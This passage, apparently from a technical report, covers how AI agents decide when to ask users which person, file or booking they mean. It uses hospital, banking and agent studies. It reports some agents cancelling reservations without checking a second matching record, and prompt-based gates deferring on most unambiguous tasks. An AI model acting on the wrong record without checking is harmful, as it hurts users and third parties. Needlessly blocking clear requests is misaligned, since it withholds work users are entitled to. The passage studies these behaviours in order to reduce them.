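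The calculation assumes that the user knows the answer. If all users remember the destination but only some remember the month, the gain from asking about the month is proportional to the share who remember it. When that share is below about 61 percent, it is better to ask about the destination.

Information gain also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. Asking which of Chen's two addresses to use may provide a full bit of information, yet for most messages either address will do. An agent that has estimated the harm of each mistake should choose the question that reduces expected harm the most, after subtracting the burden of answering it. When the matching records belong to strangers, the agent should ask the user for an identifying detail without revealing any from the records.

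### Answers that leave more than one candidate

The agent should use the answer to update the probabilities, then compare them with the threshold again. The answer "June" leaves the probability of B at 0.56, which is far too low for a cancellation, so the agent shouldn't go ahead just because it has asked a question.

Some replies don't help the agent tell the candidates apart. A user may answer "yes" to "Alex Chen or Alex Kumar?", or say "the one from work" when both are colleagues. Such a reply is about equally likely whichever Alex the user meant, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probabilities barely change. Repeating the same question will probably produce the same reply. The agent should instead ask using a detail on which the remaining candidates differ, such as "Alex Chen on the launch team, or Alex Kumar in customer success?" If that fails too, the agent can show the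 full list, or leave the action undone and explain why.

When the agent asks about a detail, it needs to take particular care over "none of these", the possibility that the user's reservation is not on its list. The example assumed that a missing reservation would be in some other month. If it is equally likely to be in May or June, the answer "May" leaves probabilities of 0.76 for A, 0.19 for D and 0.05 for "none of these", and the user has no reason to suspect that the agent is looking at the wrong list. Before cancelling, the agent should therefore confirm its choice by describing the reservation, including a detail the user has not yet mentioned.

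When a user replies "none of these", the agent should search again with any new detail the user gives. It should not try the next most probable candidate, because the user has ruled out the whole list.

### How reliable a person's answer is

Record linkage has long relied on people to judge doubtful pairs, and those people often disagree. Sorsavanh, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, searched 20,433 child health records in Laos for duplicates. They flagged 5,740 records as possible matches based on date of birth, sex and village, and three reviewers examined them all.

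| | Matches found | Above the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 3,409 | 6.8% |
| Reviewer 2 | 3,311 | 3.8% |
| Reviewer 3 | 3,240 | 1.5% |
| Consensus | 3,191 | |

Although the reviewers had trained on Lao naming customs and had 21 written criteria, each found more matches than all three agreed on. The totals may understate the disagreement, since two reviewers with similar totals can have picked different records. *A framework for a consistent and reproducible evaluation of manual review* (Gupta, Kasthurirathne and colleagues, 2022) recommends measuring agreement pair by pair, with a statistic that allows for agreement by chance, and retraining reviewers who disagree too much.

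But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. One of the Lao criteria counted two records as a match if the date of birth, sex, village and both parents' names agreed, even if the child's name differed. That makes sense for a baby first registered under a placeholder such as Eanoi ("baby"), which appeared about 500 times. But it also treats twins of the same sex as one child, and three reviewers who followed the rule perfectly would all make that mistake.

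A user who says "Chen" already knows whom they meant, so they are in a much better position than these reviewers, who had to infer from a few fields whether two records described one child.

That advantage covers only the user's intention. The travel manager knows which traveller to help but may not know which of two booking numbers is hers, and would have to check the records as a clerk would. Users can also be wrong about what their records contain, as in the earlier test where the request falsely stated that only one reservation existed. An assistant who passes on a manager's request to "email Alex" may also be guessing which Alex the manager meant. A user who is asked the next day may have forgotten which of two similar files they had in mind. Someone who asks an agent to "cancel the duplicate booking" may never have decided which booking is the duplicate. In all these cases the agent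 should show the evidence, such as dates and booking numbers, and let the user work it out.

A user who knows the answer perfectly well can still click the wrong button. The best evidence on that comes from hospitals.

### Checking the patient before placing an order

Doctors and nurses sometimes enter the right order in the wrong patient's record, which can cause serious harm. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) cites a man who lost a healthy kidney because he shared a name with the patient due for surgery. Hospitals have tried several ways to make clinicians check that they have the right patient. Some have measured the effect by counting orders that a clinician cancelled and soon placed again for a different patient.

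*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and covered 901,776 ordering sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and dismissed it with a single click. Another group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen. The third group ordered as usual.

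Two other tests had no randomised control group. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes an eight-week test in which clinicians in one department had to retype the patient's initials and year of birth. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a four-month test at five emergency departments in New York City, where clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity.

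| Check | Fall in wrong-patient orders | Time it took |
|---|---|---|
| Click to dismiss an alert | 16% | One click |
| Retype initials, gender and age | 40% | 6.6 seconds per session |
| Retype initials and year of birth | 35% | 6.2 seconds per session, 4.0 with practice |
| Confirm after a forced wait | 30% | 2.1 minutes per shift |

The percentages for the randomised trial are reductions in the odds, which are almost the same as reductions in the rate when events are this rare. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 2 to 28 percent for the alert and 29 to 50 percent for retyping, so the difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance.

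The alert is a confirmation in the sense used here, and about 84 of every 100 errors got past it. If an agent's users were as inattentive, asking them to confirm Chen for "email Alex" would only reduce the share of messages going to the wrong person from 22 percent to about 18 percent. Users should do better than that if the agent asks only when it is in doubt, because its guesses will then be wrong far more often than the clinicians' orders were. Only about 58 orders in 100,000 were for the wrong patient, so the clinicians had little reason to expect a mistake. Users of an agent that asks before every email would be in much the same position.

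Retyping works better, probably because it makes the clinician think of a particular patient instead of agreeing that the one on the screen is right. But *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* points out that the box covered only three quarters of the screen, so clinicians could copy the initials from the header of the open record behind it. Anyone who did this with the wrong record open would still pass the check. An agent that writes "Type the recipient's surname to send to Alex Chen" has the same flaw, so it should ask for the surname before showing one.

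These checks take a lot of time for each mistake they prevent. In the New York test, wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and each error averted took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, enough to answer 360 questions at 15 seconds each. Spending that much time may well be worthwhile when a drug could go to the wrong patient, but it is hardly worthwhile when the risk is a lunch invitation sent to the wrong Alex.

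People also find ways around checks that slow them down. Weatherford and colleagues report that staff can satisfy a barcode check by scanning a copy of the patient's wristband away from the bedside. They also report that updated US safety guidance dropped a recommendation to let clinicians open only one record at a time. A randomised trial had found that the limit did not reduce errors, and some clinicians had got around it by borrowing a colleague's login.

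### What a photograph does without interrupting anyone

If a patient's photograph appears at the top of the record, a clinician who has the wrong record open may notice an unfamiliar face, while one who has the right record open can carry on working. The photograph therefore draws attention mostly when something is wrong, and there is no button for clinicians to press by habit.

Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2.56 million orders at an emergency department in Boston. Clinicians placed 186 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 when the record had no photograph and 133 when it had one. After adjusting for differences between patients, clinicians and shifts, the odds of a wrong-patient order were 43 percent lower with a photograph. Displaying the photograph added no time to ordering, although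 registration staff had to take the pictures. The hospital spent less than $1,600 on six handheld devices and accessories, and expected to spend about $1,000 a year to maintain and replace them.

Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found a similar result in a children's hospital system. Across 3.4 million ordering sessions, the adjusted odds of a wrong-patient order were 40 percent lower when the patient's record had a photograph. The overall rate fell from 31.9 to 24.3 per 100,000 sessions once all three hospitals were taking photographs.

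Neither study assigned photographs at random, and patients who had one differed from those who didn't. In Boston, the sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph, and in the children's hospitals, Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to have one. Adjustment can remove only the differences the researchers measured. A later randomized trial makes the effect more credible. It compared a photograph in the banner, a photograph in a pop-up that clinicians had to click, both together, and neither. Syfrah (2018), which reproduces the trial's registry entry, lists 10,426 participants. According to AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, all three displays reduced wrong-patient orders. The banner and the pop-up did not differ significantly, so interrupting clinicians added little or no benefit.

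Photographs help least where patients look alike. The children's hospitals did not photograph babies under six months, who often share a temporary first name as well. A neonatal unit made these names more distinct by using the mother's first name, so "Babygirl Jackson" became "Wendysgirl Jackson". Columbia University reports that the odds of a wrong-patient order were 36 percent lower after the change than before it.

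An agent can use both ideas by addressing a draft to "Alex Chen, launch team" and showing his picture beside it. The user can then notice a mistake without having to answer a question. This works only if the user looks at the draft and knows Chen by sight. A shop assistant, for example, wouldn't recognise most customers from their pictures.

### Payee checks at banks

Banks run a three-way check on a far larger scale. A payer enters a name and an account number, and before the money moves, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name matches the account. The reply is a match, a close match or no match, which correspond to a link, a possible link and a non-link. A fourth reply, "verification not possible", means the check couldn't produce a result, so it should not count as evidence either way.

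The close match is the most useful reply to compare with an agent. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) explains that when the name differs slightly, such as in word order or punctuation, the bank returns the account holder's full name and the payer decides whether to go ahead. This reply gives the payer new information, whereas the hospital alert only repeated what was already in the open record.

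The UK introduced its version of the check in 2020. By the end of 2025, more than 330 organisations were making over 2.7 million checks a day, according to *Pay.UK publishes 2025 Annual Report*. Payment providers in the euro area have had to offer the check since 9 October 2025. The European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026) counts 2,768 providers in the European scheme, all but 25 of them in the euro area.

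Early results vary between countries. In Luxembourg, 60 percent of checks gave a match, 19 percent a close match and 14 percent no match, while the other 7 percent could not be carried out (ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*). Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that in France, 80 percent of 180 million transactions gave a match or partial match in the first month. Spain has had more "no match" replies than the European average. In minutes published by sepaesp.es, the Spanish payments operator Iberpay attributes this to double surnames and compound first names.

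Most of these mismatches can't be misdirected payments. If one payment in 1,000 were going to the wrong account and the check caught every one, only about one in 140 of Luxembourg's "no match" warnings would involve a misdirected payment. The rest would come from nicknames, typing errors and outdated records. Better data and matching rules can prevent many of these false warnings. LUXHUB's *VOP User Group 7* reports that such changes brought the share of full and close matches on its platform above 90 percent by December 2025. This matters, as it does in hospitals, because payers who see many false warnings may start to ignore them.

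Some evidence suggests that the checks prevent mistakes. Pay.UK's *Confirmation of Payee* reports a 53 percent reduction in a measure of the claims banks send to recover payments. In a survey for Latvia's central bank, 68 percent of people had noticed the check, and half of those said that it or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer (Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* (2026)). Neither figure isolates the effect of the checks, because other changes may have reduced the British claims, and a respondent who corrected a misspelt name could count that as preventing an incorrect transfer.

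What happens after each reply depends on who is paying. An individual sees the close match and decides whether to pay. For businesses that upload a file of payments, Convera's *Verification of Payee (VoP)* describes a rule that lets a payment proceed automatically if the match is close or the check was not possible. This in effect moves the middle category into "link", so nobody has to review every spelling difference in a payroll file. An agent's operator could do the same for harmless actions, but when the agent picked the account itself, it is harder to justify letting a payment through because the check could not run.

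A payee check tests only whether a name and an account number belong together, so more accurate matching wouldn't show whether the user meant to pay that person. If a user means to pay Alex Chen but the agent selects Alex Kumar's saved details, the name and number agree, and the bank reports a match. The check could catch this mistake only if the agent sent the bank the name the user gave instead of the one saved with the account. If the user gave only "Alex", the agent still has to ask which Alex they meant.

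## Building the rule into an agent

A threshold and a well-worded question don't help if the agent never asks, and older language models rarely asked. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten of them on 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions in which annotators marked those with more than one reading. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. Each model answered every question and, in a separate test, judged whether it was ambiguous. Another language model checked which answers asked the user for clarification.

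Nine of the ten models labeled between 55 and 80 percent of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. But when responding to those questions, the ten models asked for clarification only 0.2 to 4.9 percent of the time. Giving them relevant Wikipedia passages reduced the highest rate to 2.4 percent, even though the passages could have alerted them to other readings.

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't act on it. They suggest that this comes from training, because human raters tend to reward direct answers. But the models were also poor at recognising ambiguity. Without the passages, the nine models called 67 percent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous on average, but also 54 percent of the clear ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest gap, with 55 and 30 percent, and Qwen2.5-14B had almost none, with 70 and 68 percent. If the models had asked whenever they thought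 a question was ambiguous, most would have asked about a large share of the clear questions too.

Earlier agents showed the same gap between what they could report and what they did. In the reservation tests by Zhao and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick always counted the matching records correctly when asked. When given the same search results and a tool for cancelling, it acted in all 80 runs.

The three newest Claude and GPT models, by contrast, never acted after a search listed or counted a second match, even when the user wrongly insisted that there was only one. Each model had 160 runs with that false claim, and in every run it read both records and acted on neither. When only one record matched, the models acted in every run.

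The two records in those tests matched the request equally well, so the right decision was always to ask. The tests don't show whether a model would write to Alex Chen when his referent probability is 0.982 and ask when it is 0.784, as an action threshold of 0.945 requires. An operator can get that behaviour by putting the rule in the model's instructions, enforcing it with a check outside the model, or training the model to follow it.

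### Putting the rule in the instructions

An instruction is quick to write, but its effect depends heavily on the model. When Zhao and colleagues told agents to act only within what the user's words authorize, seven of the 36 earlier agents became selective and 16 hesitated over nearly everything.

The selective agents mostly checked the records before deciding. Six of the seven opened the second record in at least 65 percent of the runs where a search found two. One of those six, Llama 4 Maverick, never acted in the 52 runs where it opened that record, but acted in 24 of the 28 where it didn't. The instruction hardly increased how often the 16 hesitant agents checked. An operator may therefore do better with an instruction that names a step, such as "open every matching record before you cancel anything", than with a general instruction to be careful. Zhao and colleagues did not test that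 wording.

Letting an agent ask questions can also have little benefit. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) gave the small open model Qwen2.5-7B questions about financial tables and let it choose at each turn whether to ask or answer. It asked for clarification on 33 percent of the ambiguous questions and 41 percent of the clear ones. Its answer score fell from 0.31 out of 1 when it answered immediately to 0.18 when a prompt made it ask every time.

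More detailed instructions can work well, as OpenAI's confirmation policy did for purchases by GPT-5.6 Sol. But a numerical threshold in a prompt doesn't carry over from one model to another, as Matsnev found with household tasks.

### Checking the record before the tool runs

A check outside the model can block a tool call regardless of the model's output. Suresh Babu and Indukuri describe one, which they call an entity-aware action gate. For the request "send Alex the latest launch document", it works as follows.

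1. The model proposes a tool, here the one that sends email. The gate looks up which kinds of record the tool needs. A recipient is required, while a thread and an attachment are optional.
2. The gate lists the references in the request, "Alex" and "the latest launch document". An attachment is optional for the tool, but this user asked for one, so the gate has to identify the document too.
3. It retrieves candidates for each reference from contacts, recent threads and folders, and keeps the doubtful ones.
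4. It scores the candidates. The best one passes only if its score is above a confidence threshold and far enough ahead of the runner-up. The gate records the evidence for the choice, such as the person's team or the file's date.
5. If either reference fails, the gate blocks the call and asks the user a question that uses the details on which the candidates differ.
6. If both pass, the gate runs the tool with the identifiers of the chosen records.

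The tool therefore never receives a bare name like "Alex", and the recorded evidence lets an operator find out later why a message went to Chen. The gate still depends on its search. If the search returns only Kumar, he has no runner-up and may pass the gate.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested the idea on 60 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. They ran five models (Amazon Nova 2 Lite, Nova Premier, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) with six methods, for 300 runs per method. Two methods only reduced the number of tools the model could see, and another showed it a list of candidate records before it acted. The table gives percentages of runs.

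| Method | Task completed | Wrong-entity action | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Show only relevant tools | 75.0 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Show only tools for the next step | 74.3 | 25.7 | 0 |
| List candidate records first | 74.0 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Confidence gate | 31.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Gate that also requires recorded evidence | 26.0 | 0 | 74.0 |

Listing the candidates did not change the error rate of agents that had to act. Both gates prevented every wrong-entity action. Requiring evidence as well led to 17 more deferrals but prevented no more mistakes, because none were left.

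### What the gate experiment measured

The comparison favours the gates because the other four methods had to act and could not ask. When nothing in a task singled out one candidate, any action counted as wrong, so those methods were bound to fail. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that different prompts or permission to ask might have made the other agents safer. The comparison does not include an agent that has no gate but may ask when it is unsure.

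The mistakes were also concentrated in a few tasks. The published rates for each type of task imply that agents acting directly made 78 wrong-entity actions, including 25 on five truly ambiguous tasks and 40 on eight calendar tasks. All five models failed all eight calendar tasks, often by moving an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch event. Such uniform failure is a reason to check the answer key for those tasks. On the other 47 tasks, the agents were right in 222 of 235 runs.

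The gates' main weakness was that they deferred too often. The confidence gate completed 31.7 percent of its 300 runs. Its "safe success" rate was 40.0 percent because that measure also counts deferrals on truly ambiguous tasks, and the gate deferred in all 25 runs on the five such tasks. But it also deferred in 180 runs, or 60 percent of the total, on tasks with a unique right answer. Agents acting directly succeeded in 222 of the 275 runs on those tasks, while the gate succeeded in 95.

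Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no over-asking by either gate, but they looked for it only in tasks they had labelled unambiguous. They gave a task a different label if two documents had similar titles, even when the dates showed which one the user meant. Their figures show over-asking in the sense used here, which is asking when the evidence already settles what the user meant. At least 75 of the confidence gate's deferrals were on tasks with several document versions, similar accounts or near-duplicate records, and agents acting directly never chose the wrong record on those tasks.

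These gates were only prompts, so the trials show how five models followed cautious instructions, not how well a check outside the model works. A gate that used ordinary code to compare calibrated probabilities with a threshold might defer much less often or let some mistakes through.

The street check by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence for an outside check, because it ran on the shop's server and the agent could not bypass it. But it was simpler than a general gate, since one known detail always distinguished the two customers. A gate for office work has to detect that "the latest launch document" refers to a file and identify which file fits, and it will probably need a language model for both. Only the threshold comparison and the step that blocks the call can be plain code.

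### Training with a price on each question

Training can teach a model to weigh questions against mistakes if the training signal penalises both. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, studied this with a game based on SIMMC 2.1, a collection of shopping conversations set in simulated stores. The user refers to an object, and the model has to work out which one. It sees the conversation and a list of candidates with their brand, price, rating, sizes and position, but not their colour or pattern.

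At each turn the model either asks about one attribute or names an object, which ends the game. A scripted user answers every understandable question truthfully. Naming the right object earns 1 point and naming the wrong one loses 1. Each question costs 0.1, and the model can ask at most three. If $\text{acc}$ is the share of games that end with the right object and $\bar q$ is the average number of questions, the average reward is

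$$\bar r = (2\,\text{acc} - 1) - 0.1\,\bar q.$$

These scores determine when the model should answer without asking. If its best guess is right with probability $p$, answering at once earns $2p - 1$ points on average. Asking one question that settles the matter earns $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. Answering at once is better only when $p$ is above 0.95. A wrong answer scores 2 points less than a right one, which equals the penalty for 20 questions.

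In one game, a user who has been looking at tops asks how highly rated "that one" is, which could mean any of seven objects. A random guess would score $-0.71$ on average. If the model asks which sizes are available, the reply "M" leaves two objects with the same brand, price and rating. The model then asks which side of the store the object is on, which tells the two apart, and it scores 0.8.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy wrote a program, called an oracle, to count the questions each game needs. The oracle is given the right object and keeps asking about the attribute that best divides the remaining candidates until only that object is left. Of the 2,483 test games, 1,701 needed no question, 550 needed one, 184 needed two and 48 needed three or more. The last group includes 12 games that no available question could settle.

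### Why copying good decisions is not enough

The simplest way to train the model is *imitation*, in which it learns to reproduce the oracle's move at every turn. Imitation treats every departure from the oracle as the same kind of error, even though an unnecessary question loses 0.1 points and a wrong answer loses 2. If an operator made the penalty for questions five times as large, a model trained on the same examples would behave as before.

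*Reinforcement learning* takes the penalties into account, because the model tries different moves and training reinforces those that receive more reward. Khebour and Krishnaswamy built the imitation model on Qwen2.5-7B, then compared three versions of reinforcement learning that each started from it.

GRPO, a widely used training method, runs each game four times and compares the total rewards. Every move in a game gets the same credit, so if a successful game included a useful question and a redundant one, training reinforces both equally. ArCHer adds a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each move. In this version, the critic also chose whether to ask or answer, while training continued to change the model that wrote the questions.

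Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE, separates deciding whether to ask from writing the question or answer. At each turn, the imitation model writes one possible question and one possible answer. A separate chooser, which also receives a running list of the candidates that fit the user's replies so far, picks whichever it predicts will get the higher reward. Because the imitation model no longer changes, correcting a badly timed question doesn't alter how the model words its questions.

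To prepare the chooser, the researchers tried both options at each turn of 150 training games. They recorded the reward from answering immediately and the reward from answering after asking a question. The chooser first learned to predict these two rewards and the difference between them, then learned from complete games.

The table shows the percentage of games in which the model asked as many questions as the oracle and then named the right object. The last row gives the average reward over all test games. The figures for GRPO, ArCHer and BACE are averages over five training runs.

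| Questions needed | Untrained model | Imitation | GRPO | ArCHer | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.4 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Two | 1.6 | 85.9 | 66.0 | 62.3 | 85.3 |
| Three or more | 2.1 | 47.9 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 56.2 |
| Average reward | 0.486 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.940 |

The untrained model had only a general instruction to help a shopper. It asked a question in 52 percent of the games that didn't need one, and failed to ask in 74 percent of the games that did. In a separate set of 960 games, 234 of its 368 opening questions were offers, such as to add an item to the cart, and only six asked which object the user meant. Specific prompts helped somewhat. The model scored 0.584 when told to answer at once and 0.684 when made to ask exactly one question every time.

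Models trained with GRPO and ArCHer did worse in games where one question was not enough, mostly because they answered too early. In one of the five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions partway through training. By the end, it answered after one question in 84 percent of the games that needed more.

### What the chooser learned

BACE clearly beat GRPO and ArCHer on games that needed several questions, but its lead over imitation was tiny. A 0.002 difference in average reward corresponds to one fewer wrong answer in 1,000 games. Among games that needed three or more questions, its advantage was four games out of 48.

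The chooser's decisions were also simple. In every run, more than 99 percent followed the rule "ask while more than one candidate remains". Since the chooser already had a list of the remaining candidates, a programmer could have written that rule in one line. Learning it took 18 to 19 hours on a specialised processor, after 3.3 hours of training for the imitation model.

The rule works because of how the game is set up. With two equally likely candidates, guessing is worth 0 and asking is worth 0.9, so the penalty for a question would have to exceed 1 before guessing became better. The length of the list also revealed whether the first question was needed, because clear requests came with a list of one object. An agent with an address book faces a harder decision, since Kumar is still on the list even when the probability that the user meant Chen is 0.982.

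The separate chooser did better when it was added to a weaker imitation model. Khebour and Krishnaswamy had trained the main imitation model partly on 18,600 artificial games, because few real games needed several questions. An imitation model trained only on real games earned a reward of 0.908. Adding a chooser to that model raised the reward to 0.945 after 2,000 games, averaged over three training runs. This was higher than any result in the table, so a chooser may be most useful when good examples of long exchanges are scarce.

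Training was not always stable. In one shorter run, the chooser's estimates for asking and answering became almost equal, and its behaviour swung widely. After one round of training it asked on none of the turns with several candidates left, and two rounds later it asked on 84 percent of them. An operator who trains such a component should test the finished version, since earlier versions may have behaved quite differently.

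### Rewarding what a question reveals

A reward for the final result says little about which question helped. Li and colleagues therefore reward each question for the information in the user's reply. If $y$ is the correct answer, the reward is based on

$$\text{gain} = \log P(y \mid \text{conversation with the reply}) - \log P(y \mid \text{conversation without the reply}).$$

A fixed copy of the model computes both probabilities. Suppose a table lists a company's tax losses for 2018 and 2019, and the user asks for "the amount". If the user's reply, "2019", raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. In an example from the paper, an untrained model asked for "more context", the user repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

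This reward can't teach a model to ask if the model never tries asking. Li and colleagues therefore added 0.3 points when the model asked at least once about an ambiguous question. They subtracted 0.3 when it answered an ambiguous question without asking, or asked about a clear one. The model also earned points for the accuracy of its final answer.

On 1,952 questions about financial tables, the trained Qwen2.5-7B asked about 87 percent of the ambiguous ones and 26 percent of the clear ones. It scored 0.795 on its answers, against 0.581 for a model that had learned only from examples and never asked. When trained without the bonus and penalties for asking, it asked about only 17 percent of the ambiguous questions. When trained without the information reward, it still asked about 76 percent, but its score fell to 0.744. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may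 be due to chance.

Only about 16 percent of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, so if the model asks for clarification on 26 percent of the clear ones, about three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. After the same training, another model, Gemma-2-9B, asked about 81 percent of the ambiguous questions and 3 percent of the clear ones, so only about one in six of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. An operator can't assume that a training method will produce the same amount of over-asking in every model.

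Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied a similar reward to agents that use tools. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to work alongside a customer-service agent in tau-bench. After each tool call, the small model decides whether to ask the customer something. Its reward is the change in the average log probability, per word or part of a word, that it gives to a description of what the customer really wants. Asking nothing gets a reward of zero, and a distracting question can get a negative one.

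The small model was trained only on the online shop, then tested with five agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate across the agents and both settings rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. With an untrained model more than four times the size, the rate fell slightly, to 23.0 percent. The trained model asked 1.2 questions per task, but total steps rose by only 0.3, partly because some agents needed fewer tool calls.

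Most of the failures had other causes. The trained questioner raised the success rate of one agent, Qwen3-8B, from 15.4 to 17.8 percent. Giving that agent the customer's full intentions from the start raised it only to 18 percent, so better questions could do little more for it. Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good, but success fell to 13.2 percent.

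The questioner runs after a tool call, which limits how well it can prevent actions on the wrong person, file or account. It can help when a search has failed or returned two customers, but if the call has just cancelled the wrong flight, the question comes too late. To prevent irreversible mistakes, the questioner would have to run before the call.

Like information gain in general, neither reward for information reflects the user's time or the harm of a mistake.

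### Simulated users and fixed prices

The users in all three training studies were computer programs with access to the right answer. They replied at once, however many questions the agent asked. A real user may misread the question, be away from the screen or have forgotten which file they meant. These studies therefore can't show how much a trained agent would annoy people, or whether people would answer its tenth question of the day as carefully as its first.

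In the shopping game, BACE removes every candidate that doesn't match a reply, so one wrong answer about size would eliminate the right object for the rest of the game. An agent that treated replies as evidence would lower that object's probability instead, and a later answer could raise it again. The game also doesn't let the agent leave the task undone. In one case with 39 candidates, BACE used up its three questions, one of them a repeat, and then had to guess among the ten remaining objects.

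Li and colleagues tested how an unreliable simulated user affects training by replacing GPT-4o, their usual simulator, with smaller models that had the same information about what the user meant. The results hardly changed with a 7-billion-parameter model, but with a 3-billion-parameter model the trained agent asked about only 46 percent of ambiguous questions, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. The 3-billion-parameter simulator's reply matched what the user meant in only one of the eight cases checked. For example, when asked which period the user meant, it answered 2019, but the intended answer was the change from the first quarter to the second. The agent had learned that asking this simulated user seldom helped.

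Simulated users can also be too helpful. Deng and colleagues used a simulated user that revealed details only when asked a specific question, because otherwise the model could earn rewards by asking vague questions. An operator who trains on simulated users should therefore vary how cooperative and accurate they are.

Another limitation is that Khebour and Krishnaswamy used the same penalties for every object, 0.1 for a question and 2 for a mistake. A model trained this way may not require more confidence to act without asking when the task is a salary review rather than a lunch invitation. Training could vary the penalties and tell the model which ones apply, but none of these studies tried that.

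It may be simpler to keep the thresholds for asking outside the model. The model would find the candidates, estimate their probabilities and write the question. Separate code would look up the threshold for the proposed action, compare it with the calibrated probability, and either run the tool or send the question. An operator could then make the agent more careful with salary reviews by changing one number, without retraining the model or making the agent ask more questions about lunch invitations.

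## Measuring wrong-entity errors in use

An operator needs several rates to measure how often a running agent picks the wrong record, because any single rate can make the agent look better than it is. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 requests in which the store always contained the record the user meant. A request is clear if the evidence available to the agent was enough to identify that record, and ambiguous otherwise.

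| What the agent did | Clear requests | Ambiguous requests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on the right record without asking | 800 | 15 | 815 |
| Acted on the wrong record without asking | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Asked, then acted on the right record | 72 | 60 | 132 |
| Asked, but got no answer and did nothing | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Reported no match | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The agent made 20 wrong-entity actions. If it made 8,000 tool calls in all, most of them searches, that is 0.25 percent of calls. It is also 2.1 percent of the 967 actions that sent or changed something, and 2.0 percent of requests. Of the 20 mistakes, 17 were on ambiguous requests, so the agent made a mistake on 17 percent of ambiguous requests. It acted without asking on 32 of them and was wrong 53 percent of the time, which is no better than choosing at random between two people.

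The error rates per action and per request are close here only because the agent acted on most requests. If an agent asks for clarification on 900 of 1,000 requests, gets no replies, and acts on the other 100 with five mistakes, its error rate is 0.5 percent per request and 5 percent per action.

The agent asked unnecessarily on 82 of the 900 clear requests, or 9 percent, which accounted for more than half of its 150 questions. In 1.5 percent of requests, it reported no match when the record existed. It completed 94.7 percent of requests. An operator should publish these rates alongside the wrong-entity rate, since an agent can lower that rate to zero by asking every time.

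Labelers should judge each request on the evidence the agent had, before looking at the outcome. If the agent asks which Alex to email and the user answers "Chen", the question may still have been worth asking, because Chen had a probability of 0.784 and would be the answer most of the time anyway.

An error rate can depend heavily on its denominator. *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit* reports 492 errors in 4,942 orders. That is 10 errors per 100 orders but 780 per 100 admissions, because each patient had about 78 orders.

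### Choosing which actions to check

Nobody can check every action, and a plain random sample would consist mostly of easy cases. The operator can instead sample in bands.

1. Sort the actions the agent took without asking by score, with a narrow band just above the action threshold and wider bands higher up.
2. Choose how precisely to estimate the error rate in each band. If a band has $N$ actions, $p$ is a first guess at the share that were right and $w$ is the tolerated margin of error, the number to check is

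$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)\,N}{1.96^2\,p(1-p) + w^2(N-1)}.$$

3. Draw that many actions at random from the band and ask each user soon afterwards whom they meant. An open question, such as "Which Alex was this for?", is better than showing the name the agent chose.
4. Multiply each band's error rate by the band's share of all actions, and add up the results.

For a band of 1,000 actions with $p$ at 0.95, a margin of 3 percentage points requires 169 checks, and a margin of 7 points requires 36. The next table uses invented results for 10,000 actions and a threshold of 0.945.

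| Score | Actions | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.945 to 0.97 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 50 |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 3,000 | 150 | 3 | 2.0% | 60 |
| Above 0.99 | 6,000 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 14 | 1.5% | 150 |

The 14 mistakes are 2.8 percent of the actions checked, but the weighted rate is 1.5 percent because the sample over-represents doubtful cases. An operator who checked only the lowest band would find 50 of the estimated 150 mistakes. The top band also needs checking, and more thoroughly than in this sample, because its estimate is based on a single mistake and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to about 220 mistakes.

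The same method works for the other outcomes. Checking a sample of "no match" reports shows how often the agent missed the entity the user meant. When the agent asked and the user replied, the reply already labels the intended entity.

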